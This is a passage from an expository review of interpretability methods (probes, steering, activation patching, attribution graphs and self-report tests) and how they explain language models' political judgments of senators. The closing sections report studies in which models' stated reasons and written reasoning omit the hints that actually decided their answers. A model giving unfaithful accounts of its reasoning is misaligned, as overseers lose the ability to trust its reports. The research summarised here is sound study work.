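A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. In Llama-2, one head in layer 26 predicted the vote scores with a correlation of 0.840, almost as well as the best head in the model. But when Kim and colleagues steered only layers 22 to 32, the slant of the text didn't change, and its correlation with steering strength was −0.022. When they steered layers 1 to 21, the correlation was 0.540. The late heads may contain a copy of the information that nothing else in the network uses. Or steering that late may leave too few layers for the change to affect the model's words, which is why Tam avoided the last layer.

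Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after the tuning that turns it into a chat model. To deal with superposition, she used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activations down into a few active features at a time. Two of the features she steered matched recognisable political content: attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. Steering either feature changed the partisan reading by the same amount in both models, because adding a fixed list of numbers always changes the reading by a fixed amount. But the generated text differed. When she steered the anti-Biden feature, the untuned model completed a sentence about federal diversity programmes with "a joke", while the chat model gave a neutral description.

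She concludes that tuning cuts the connection between the partisan direction and the text. That seems too strong, because her earlier experiment changed the same chat model's text by pushing along the whole direction. Tuning probably weakens the connection rather than removing it. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral-7B when they asked it about higher taxes on the rich and steered it to the right. In the middle layers, the most likely next word shifted from "positive" towards "negative". In the last two layers, it was "subject", apparently the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

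The reading can also reflect things other than politics. Across 84 prompts, the chat model's average reading was slightly on the Republican side, at 0.169, even though its answers were balanced. About two thirds of that was a constant that came from the tweets used to train the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responded to numbered lists, cited statistics and formal language. Republicans had used that style more often in the tweets, so the chat model's formal style moved the reading toward the Republican side.

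Successful steering shows that shifting activations along a direction can change the model's text, not that the model relies on that direction without steering. These experiments also steered essays and opinions rather than comparisons of two politicians. A model might have a reading for both Markey and Booker and still choose between them by fame or order of mention, much as the models that compared rivers often gave answers that contradicted their own numbers. A direct test would shift the reading for one senator while the model processes his name, then check whether the verdict changes as the new difference between the two readings predicts.

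### Using readings as measurements

Readings have advantages over verdicts for building a scale. A probe needs one run per senator, or 102 runs instead of 5,151 comparisons. Because each run involves only one senator, the order of presentation can't affect the result, and the model can't reply that neither senator is liberal. Readings may also indicate how far apart senators are, which even perfectly consistent verdicts do not.

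Probes do not remove the effect of the prompt. Kim and colleagues recorded activations just before the model imitated a lawmaker, so their probes may measure how the model expects that lawmaker to talk. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that telling a model to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint reorganises how it represents words. A researcher therefore has to use the same prompt for every senator, and should check whether a different prompt changes the senators' order.

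A more basic difficulty is that a probe needs labels, which usually come from an existing scale. Fitting a probe to DW-NOMINATE picks out whatever in the activations predicts the votes, and fitting one to the opinions of party activists could pick out a somewhat different direction. A probe's agreement with the scale it was fitted to is therefore much weaker evidence about the model than the agreement between ChatGPT's verdicts and DW-NOMINATE, because nobody had fitted the verdicts to the votes.

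Labels from one group can still be useful for another. A researcher could train a probe on members of Congress, whose votes are on record, and apply it to candidates who have never held office. The results for news outlets suggest that this can work within one country's politics, but the results for foreign parties show that it can fail badly elsewhere. A researcher could also define the direction with pairs of opposed words instead of scores. *Persona Perspectives* uses ten pairs for each direction and averages the differences between their activations. This approach could measure a property with no published scale, such as how much a federal agency produces knowledge, but the choice of words determines what is measured.

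None of this reveals the sources behind a reading. A value of −0.5 for Markey is a single summary that the network could have derived from his votes, newspaper profiles or published ideology scores. A probe could give nearly the same readings for a model that learned from the news and for one that copied published scales. Steering can't separate the sources either, because it changes the whole summary rather than just the part that came from the news. To find that part, a researcher would have to go back to the training documents, though she could use the direction to decide what to trace, as in the method of Kowal and colleagues.

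## Finding the components that produce the verdict

Steering changes the activations by adding something the model did not compute, so it can't identify the parts that normally produce an answer. Activation patching comes closer because it only copies activations the model computed on one prompt into its run on another.

### Copying activations between two runs

The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In one, for example, Markey's label could read "(D-MA)", and in the other "(R-MA)". The researcher then takes four steps:

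1. Run the original prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run the changed prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but at one place in the network overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Compute how much of the original answer comes back:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{changed}}{\text{original} - \text{changed}}$$

She repeats the last two steps for every place she wants to test. Suppose the log-odds that the model names Markey over Booker are 1.0 with the original prompt and −2.0 with the changed one. If copying one attention head's output raises them to −0.5, it restores 1.5 of the 3.0 lost, or half.

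This measures only how much of the label's effect the head carries. Both prompts contain Markey's name, so any effect the name has regardless of the party label cancels out. To study that effect, the researcher would need a different second prompt. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results also depend on how large a piece of the network the researcher copies and how they measure the answer.

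Redundancy is a problem here too, because it can make a head's score depend on the direction of copying. If two heads both carry the party label and either is enough for the verdict, copying either one from the original run into the changed run fully restores the original verdict, so each scores 100%. Copying either one from the changed run into the original has no effect, so each scores 0%.

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used patching to study models' political opinions. They had four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rate their agreement with 239 policy statements, and with rewrites of those statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some rewrites reversed the meaning, and others changed only the grammar. The grammar-only rewrites typically moved Gemma-3-4B's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

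To find where the change happens, they copied activations from the original statement's run into the rewritten statement's run, one layer at a time and only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. Copying the complete output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best. Copying only the output of a layer's attention heads, or only that of its neurons, restored them much less.

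Part of this result is guaranteed, because everything that affects the rating passes through the last layer at that token. Copying that layer's complete output there must therefore restore the original rating. Copying also works in the middle layers, which is more informative because the network must have gathered much of the difference by then. Huang and colleagues point out that the places where copying restores the answer may not be where the effect of the wording begins. They also studied the model's own agreement with policies, not its comparisons of politicians.

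### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In the river experiments, the model had to recall facts before it could compare them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) removes that step by putting the facts in the question: "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The model only has to combine each numeral with its unit.

If $r$ is the numeral and $s$ the size of the unit in metres, the true difference on a logarithmic scale has two parts:

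$$\text{margin} = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral part is 1.96, which favours the first length, and the unit part is −2, which favours the second. They almost cancel out, leaving a margin of −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on comparisons of lengths and masses. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply when it was near zero. This pattern alone doesn't show how the models make the comparison, because a model that converted units correctly but with some random error would also fail mostly on close pairs.

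They therefore tried to predict each model's preference, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two answers. They fitted surrogate regressions to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each regression explained ($R^2$) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

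| What the regression used | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Numeral and unit differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

The gap between 0.836 and 0.690 is weaker evidence than it looks. A regression on the true margin fits a straight line, but a model could be about equally sure of the answer whether one length is ten times the other or ten thousand times. Coarse steps could then fit the model's confidence better than a line does, even if the model converts the units perfectly.

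The close pairs are more convincing. When their units differ, the length with the larger numeral always has the smaller unit. Which numeral is larger should therefore be almost useless for predicting which length is greater, yet it predicts most of the model's preference. Neither exact unit conversion nor exact conversion with random error added would produce this pattern.

In the senator study, the close pairs are senators from the same party, such as Markey and Booker, so a researcher would have to test a similar regression on those pairs separately.

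Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers depend on the two cues. They did not know in advance which activations carry each cue, so they used distributed alignment search to look for two groups of directions in the activations, one for the numeral difference and one for the unit difference. Swapping the activations' values along these directions between prompts should change the answer in the predicted way.

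Suppose the model is processing "110 cm or 1.2 m". The researchers replace the numeral part of its activations with the one from "3 m or 800 m", which should carry a difference of −2.43. They replace the unit part with the one from "5 km or 7 m", which should carry +3. The sum is +0.57, so the model should now choose the first length, 110 cm, although its prompt hasn't changed.

They trained the search on 20,000 such swaps and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The swaps changed the answer as predicted more often than those in repeat searches for other quantities, such as the two lengths in a common unit. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. But the searches for other quantities also did better than chance, so the activations seem to contain some information about the converted lengths.

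A search trained to change a model's answers may do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Searches for the other quantities could have done the same but did worse, so this is less likely to explain the whole result. Sasaki and colleagues still state that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

These experiments cover attributes stated in the prompt. A model that compares senators must first recall their attributes, and the study doesn't test that step or show where the model learned what a centimetre is. The results also apply to short, immediate answers. When a version of Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it often converted the units explicitly, but sometimes it just noted that one quantity was far larger.

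### One judgment and several answer formats

Researchers and companies also use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on the form of the question. Gemma-3-12B gave two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged grammar, logical inference, similarity of meaning, the quality of chatbot answers, and customer reviews. For each task, the researchers built pairs of prompts that should receive opposite ratings.

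They wanted the circuit behind the ratings, meaning the small set of components and connections that accounts for them. A network has far too many connections to patch one by one, so they estimated the effect of each connection from a sender to a receiver:

$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{sender}_{\text{original}} - \text{sender}_{\text{changed}}) \cdot \text{gradient at receiver}$$

If the sender's output differs by 2 between the prompts and the expected rating rises by 0.3 for each unit added at the receiver, the estimated effect is 0.6 rating points. One forward and one backward calculation per pair of prompts gives the estimates for all connections. The researchers ranked the connections by these estimates, then restored the top ones to check the estimates.

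Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. For Gemma-3-27B on chatbot answers, five connections were enough. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing in any combination. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on chatbot answers and reviews. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered the difference more slowly on inference and only partly on reviews.

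Such small numbers don't necessarily mean that a judgment is simple. As in the example with party labels, the circuit carries only what differs between two matched prompts, and the model may need much more of the network to read either one.

The researchers traced a second circuit for each task, using yes-or-no or category answers instead of ratings. The two circuits shared a part in the middle and late layers, which the researchers call the latent evaluator, and then split into separate parts for each answer format. Of 17 attention heads analysed in Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for categories.

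Switching off the shared part destroyed the ratings. In four of the five models, this usually damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of components, but that is a fairly low standard for calling the shared part a specialised evaluator. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching it off cut accuracy on a test of clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%, compared with about 20% for the random sets.

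If the shared part contains the judgment, copying its activations into a prompt with another format should transfer the verdict too. Feldhus and colleagues copied them from a prompt that earned a top rating into one that would normally get a negative category. The table shows how often this turned the category positive.

| Model | Similarity | Inference | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 66.4% |
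| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 4.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgment is stable but the formatting parts are fragile, so some of those parts do not work with activations copied from another format. This fits Qwen2.5-7B very well. It is harder to test for the other models, because the researchers take a successful transfer as support for a shared judgment and attribute a failed one to the formatting parts. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean that the shared part's activations depend on the format. Separate evidence for their conclusion is that pushing the activations along a single direction changed the ratings even where copying the whole pattern did not change the category.

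The possible separation between the model's internal signal and the stage that formats its verdict matters for a scale built from forced choices, because formatting can hide the signal's strength or change the verdict. Suppose the signal favours Markey over Booker by 0.3 and Markey over a moderate Democrat by 3.0. If the last stage always outputs the name with the higher value, it outputs Markey in both comparisons, and the verdicts don't show the tenfold difference. If that stage also adds 0.5 to whichever name comes first, the order decides the verdict between Markey and Booker but doesn't affect the other comparison.

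The formatting stage might also treat some senators differently from others. ChatGPT's tendency to answer "neither" about conservative Republicans could arise at this stage, even if the network had ranked them internally. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this.

Researchers could instead read the judgment from inside the network. Feldhus and colleagues found a single direction that, in most cases, tracked the ratings nearly as well as a probe trained on human labels. On the small set of chatbot answers, the direction did better than the model's written rating in four of the five models. But on reviews, averaging the model's five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, worked better and doesn't require searching the network.

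The experiments didn't ask the model to name one of two items, so these consequences for senators are an extrapolation. Such forced choices may even be safer than ratings. Feldhus and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found that models' relative preferences were often consistent when their absolute ratings were not. A researcher could check whether ratings and comparisons put the senators in the same order.

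The shared evaluator receives all the text it judges in the prompt. It does not separate what the model learned from different training sources, and none of the five tasks is political.

### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

A few experiments study a choice between sources, though only in a very coarse sense. They put a false statement in the prompt, so the model has to answer either from its parameters or from the prompt.

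Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They used only questions the model answered correctly without the false statement. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked the flow of information between parts of the prompt, one stretch of layers at a time. Information from the question reached the last token first. In later layers, the last token got "Paris" mostly from the word "France" and "Rome" from the word "Rome".

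They then scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much it contributed to either answer. Some late heads, which they call memory heads, favoured "Paris", while others, called context heads, favoured "Rome". Across eight models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of answers drawn from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share drawn from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

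In one of their smaller experiments, which is more relevant to the senators, the prompt stated both that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. GPT-2 XL answered "Paris" 97.6% of the time, but it copied the city from the prompt and no longer recalled it from the word "France". A document that states a fact the model has memorized can thus replace memory as the source of the answer without changing the answer. A deletion test would miss this, because without the document the model would go back to recalling the city and give the same answer.

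Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, also studied the competition between recalling a fact and repeating a false one, and found places in the attention where changing the weights controls which one wins. Later work supports the existence of such heads but not the idea that each has a fixed job:

- Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the result on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B.
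- *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that the heads' effects vary with the subject of the question, and more so in larger models.
- *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes the division into two types and argues that memory and prompt overlap within the same heads.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) report in *Memory vs. Context?* that heads swapped roles in an experiment by Li and colleagues after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Their own study did not examine heads. They asked 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters about capitals, companies, books and other subjects, with a false statement in each prompt. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, though model families differed a lot.

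The balance between memory and the prompt was also very sensitive to wording. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it in several other models. Tuning after pretraining made one model family rely more on memory and another rely on it less.

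A claim like "this model gives 70% weight to its memory" applies only to one way of asking about one kind of fact. Someone who adds documents to a question about senators would have to measure the balance between memory and documents with their own prompt, and measure it again if they changed the wording.

The internal methods are also harder to use on larger models. According to *That's Deprecated!* (2025), larger models stay closer to what they learned in training and are harder to steer, at least on well-known subjects. The balance between memory and prompt may therefore be hardest to change when a large model is asked about famous senators.

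Comparing two articles that are both in the prompt, or were both seen in training, requires a finer distinction. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) traces how the order of conflicting passages in the prompt affects the activations and the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, and finds the same main trends in GPT-OSS-20B. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts with contradictory examples. In Qwen3-4B, two tasks shared 10 of the top 20 attention heads in one group but only 4 of the top 20 in another, so the heads that matter for one task may not matter for the next.

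*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closest to the question about training sources. It examines conflicts between two claims a model learned in training, using both invented biographies and real facts. The heads that contributed most were mainly in the last layers. A head there could help determine which claim the model repeats, but identifying it doesn't show which documents the model learned the claim from, or how many.

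In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) shows that even the claim that a head has a particular job needs several kinds of evidence. He tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks, including arithmetic and picking the largest or smallest number. For calculations with clock times, switching off five heads in Qwen2.5-7B badly damaged the answers. Restoring only the most important head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from switching off that head.

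That would usually be enough to call it a head for adding or subtracting times. But when Quirke moved its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. The corresponding rise was 1.34 in a control that moved activations between prompts asking for the same calculation. So the head carried something general about the prompts instead of an instruction to add. He found no head that passed all his tests, though he ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

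Anyone who claims to have found a "party head" in the senator comparisons would need to run the same control. If the original prompt is about a Democrat, and copying in the head's activations from a prompt about another Democrat changes the verdict as much as copying them from a prompt about a Republican, then the head carries other information, either in addition to party or instead of it.

### Attribution graphs

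Patching identifies heads and layers, which mix many attributes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs to trace an answer through more recognisable units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the method works.

First, the researchers train transcoders, which imitate the network's neurons but use a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as "Massachusetts" or "climate policy". They then build a replacement model for one particular prompt, with these features in place of the neurons. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had for that prompt. With those weights and a few other quantities fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

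$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } t = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly its output reaches feature $t$. In the graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer, the points are features and the arrows are the larger effects.

The transcoders never match the neurons exactly. The graph therefore includes error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoders missed. As a result, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this says nothing about how much the features explain. Suppose a graph gave these contributions to the log-odds for Markey:

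| Part of the graph | Activity × strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Green New Deal" feature | 2.0 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Progressive reputation" feature | 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | | 0.8 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The total would match the model's actual log-odds, but 44% of it would come from unlabeled error nodes. If the researcher left these nodes out of her drawing, the Green New Deal would appear to account for 60% of the verdict instead of a third.

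With the attention weights fixed, the graph can show what information moves from Markey's name to the verdict, but not why the network attended to his name more than to Booker's. In a comparison, that difference in attention may be much of what needs explaining. For example, a graph might attribute the verdict to Markey's record on climate when the model retrieved that record only because his name came first.

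Work in 2026 has extended the method but not removed this limit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes images as well as text, again with fixed attention. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source tool for building the graphs, and lists attention as the first thing to add. It also notes that the transcoders take a lot of compute to train. They are trained to minimise their errors in imitating the neurons, which is only an indirect measure of how well the replacement model works. Training directly for the replacement model's performance gave unstable results.

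Each graph describes one prompt, so the senator study would need 5,151 graphs, and someone would have to check whether a feature means the same thing in each. So far, there is little research of this kind on political questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "political neurons" and describes the internal mechanisms of political stance as previously unexplored. Like the work of Huang and colleagues, it deals with the opinions a model expresses rather than how it compares politicians.

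Even a perfect graph, like a probe's reading, would not show which texts the model learned about the Green New Deal from. To study the effect of a single source, a researcher could make two copies of an open model and train one of them a little further on one article about Markey. She could then ask both copies about Markey and Booker, and copy activations from the trained one into the other. The places where this carries over the change in the verdict would show where the article's effect appears in the network. This is the same patching method, except that the runs would differ only in whether the model was trained on the article, instead of in a word of the prompt. It would need a separate round of training for each article, and it would measure the effect of training on the article last, which may differ from the article's effect among the billions of words in the original training data.

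## Asking the model how it weighed the evidence

Another way to find out what counted towards a verdict is to ask the model, which also works with closed models. ChatGPT often gives reasons without being asked, as it did when it named Markey over Booker and went on to discuss climate policy.

Wu and colleagues warn that these reasons may not explain the verdict. Once the model has written "Markey", that name helps to determine the explanation. The model may list what people usually write about a liberal senator, and it could write the same list if order of mention had decided the verdict. A researcher can test for this by changing "Markey" to "Booker" in the model's answer and letting the model continue from there. If the reasons it gives for Booker are just as fluent, its reasons for Markey are little evidence of why it chose him.

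This objection shows that an explanation can be unfaithful, but a model might still be able to describe the weights it gives to evidence. To test whether it can, researchers need a case in which they know the weights and the model can't have read them anywhere.

### Weights that no text contains

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such a case with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, in *Self-Interpretability*. They made up 100 buyers, each making a different kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each buyer, the two options always differed on the same five numerical attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

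Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for floor area and −90 for ceiling height, so he likes large condos with low ceilings. Condo A is larger than condo B by 0.5 of the range of floor areas, and its ceiling is higher by 0.4 of the range of ceiling heights. A's score minus B's is 60 × 0.5 − 90 × 0.4 = −6, so Macbeth picks B.

The researchers trained both models further on 50 such choices per buyer. The training text contained the options and the choices, but never the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each buyer and estimated the weights behind them with a logistic regression:

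$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5$$

Here $d_1$ is the difference between the options on the first attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range, and $\beta_1$ is the weight inferred from the choices. The formula leaves out a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each option's scale value replaced by a weighted sum of its attributes.

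Finally, the researchers gave the models pairs of options and asked only how heavily the models had weighted each attribute. Each choice and each report came from a separate conversation, so a model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports per buyer.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights revealed by choices and the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
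| Stated weights and weights revealed by choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with statements from the untrained models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is the control. The buyers' weights were random and favoured low ceilings as often as high ones, so a model could not do well by assuming that most buyers like high ceilings. The original models had never seen the buyers' choices, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models' reports must therefore reflect something they had learned from the choices.

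For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the buyers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The improvement was large. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

### Relying on a report with a correlation of 0.5

A correlation of 0.5 is surprisingly high, given that the models were never shown the weights in writing. But the stated weights account for only a quarter of the variation in the actual ones, which is too little for the reports to replace measurements.

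Suppose a model says it gave an attribute a weight of 80. If stated and actual weights both vary about as much as the random ones did, and roughly follow bell curves, we can calculate what the statement is worth:

| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the actual weight | 40 | 60 |
| Typical error of that estimate | 50 | 38 |
| Chance that the actual weight is negative | 21% | 6% |
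| Chance that the reports rank two attributes correctly | 67% | 77% |

At 0.5, if the model's answer lists an attribute as counting strongly in an option's favour, there is about a one in five chance that the attribute actually counted against that option.

The reports may be somewhat more accurate than this, because 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly. If GPT-4o had learned the random weights perfectly, and only estimation error kept the first correlation at 0.84 instead of 1, its reports would correlate with its true weights at about 0.54 / 0.84, or 0.64. But the figures combine 500 weights from 100 kinds of purchase, so the reports could be excellent for some purchases and useless for others. A researcher who asks only about senators wouldn't know whether the reports she got were accurate.

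### Weights the models already had

ChatGPT isn't trained to use a set of random weights before it compares senators, so Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new buyers for whom the models had been taught no weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. They estimated the models' own weights from 100 choices per buyer. Before the models were trained on accurate reports of their weights, their stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

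These results are closer to the senator study but harder to interpret, because they have no equivalent of the control. A model's ideas about what people want from a cereal may affect both its choices and its reports, so the two could agree even if the model had no information about its own weights. The improvement could also come partly from learning how to use the scale. Before training, a model might report a weight of 80 for price to mean that price mattered a lot, when high prices counted against an option and the correct report was −80.

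A model asked what makes one senator more liberal than another may give the conventional answer, that it depends on votes and public statements. This may be partly true, but it would miss any effect of fame or order of mention, which are the effects a researcher most needs to know about. A form with one box for each of five attributes makes this worse, since the model can't report a cue that has no box.

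To check the reports for senators, she would have to code the senators' attributes and fit the regression to the verdicts, which would already give her estimates of the weights. Reports would be most useful for attributes she can't code, such as the tone of decades of press coverage, but she would have no way to check those reports.

### Whether choices and reports have the same cause

A model's report could be accurate for at least two reasons. The model might use the same internal information to choose and to report, or training might have changed its choices and its self-description separately. Plunkett and colleagues did not test which of these happened.

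The difference matters when something in the prompt, such as an added instruction or document, makes the model give less weight to party. A report that draws on the same information as the choice should then change too, but a separately learned description might stay the same and become wrong.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, favours a common cause for a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. It cites Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when training could adjust only a single steering vector. This restriction leaves much less capacity to learn a separate description, although a single vector can still have two unrelated effects.

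In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 buyers. All five learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between actual and intended weights, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stated and actual weights ended up negatively correlated, which the researchers can't fully explain.

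A further run of the largest model shows how far choices and reports can diverge:

| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model's choices gave no reason to suspect that its reports were poor. The training never included examples of reports. The delay between the improvement in choices and the improvement in reports may be particular to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma 4, only the model with 31 billion parameters produced accurate reports, and in those runs the choices and reports improved together.

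The researchers suspect that reports become accurate when the weights are stored in layers early enough for the parts of the network that produce reports to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model's reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They also compared which parts of the network matter for choosing and for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new buyer. One model in each pair started from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. All 64 chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately. For each model, they scored how much every newly trained part contributed to each task, then computed the similarity between the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

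As a more direct check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depend on some of the same parts.

Researchers can't yet use the similarity score to test a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The groups also differ in how much training their starting versions had, which could affect the scores in other ways. Within the 1,000-step version, where the amount of training was the same for all 100 buyers, the correlation between the similarity score and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.20.

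### Training a model to predict deletion tests

A researcher can ask a model how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, instead of asking how much weight it gave that part. She can check the reply by deleting that part and running the model again. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer such questions about themselves.

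Researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded what a model answered with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model on about 12,600 examples to predict the effect of removing the hint. A prediction counted as correct only if the copy got both whether the answer would change and which option the original model would pick without the hint. They also trained a different model to make the same predictions.

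| Model to explain | Predictions by its own trained copy | Predictions by the other model, trained | Its own predictions without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The last column matters most to anyone who asks a model about itself. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on two thirds of the test questions, but without training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It could describe its own behaviour clearly and confidently, but the description was nearly always wrong.

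After training, each model's copy explained it better than the other model did, though for Llama the advantage was only 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that another model doesn't have. But in this task, the copy could predict what the original model would say without the hint simply by answering the question as if the hint weren't there. The copy's answer is a better guide than another model's, but the copy can produce it without knowing how the hint affected the original answer.

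In another of their experiments, the copy had to predict how the answer would change if the researchers patched activations from another prompt into the original model. Qwen3-8B's copy was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. In a third experiment, models had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature. Llama-3.1-8B's copy scored 76.2 out of 100, and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first matched its activations to those of the smaller model. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, so a model can have it even when explaining a different model.

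A political scientist could use the same method for prompts that contain tweets. She would delete tweets from some of the prompts, train a copy of the model on the results, and have the copy predict the effects of deletions in the remaining prompts. The original model, and therefore its scale, would stay unchanged. But she would need thousands of real deletions first, and Li and colleagues say that explanations must be checked with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

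### Reasoning written before the verdict

If the model gives its reasons before its verdict, Wu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply, because the model can't have based them on a verdict it hasn't written yet. The reasons can also affect the verdict, as they did in the comparisons of rivers.

Written reasoning can still omit what decided the answer, and Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that it can do so systematically. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models didn't mention a hint in their reasoning even when it determined their answer. Li and colleagues took their experiment with hints from that study. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the 2023 and 2025 studies, so the rates found there may not apply to current models.

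These studies test what a model mentions without being asked, while Plunkett and colleagues test what it can report when asked about a particular attribute. A model might fail the first test and pass the second, so a researcher who suspects that order matters should ask about order explicitly as well as swap the names.

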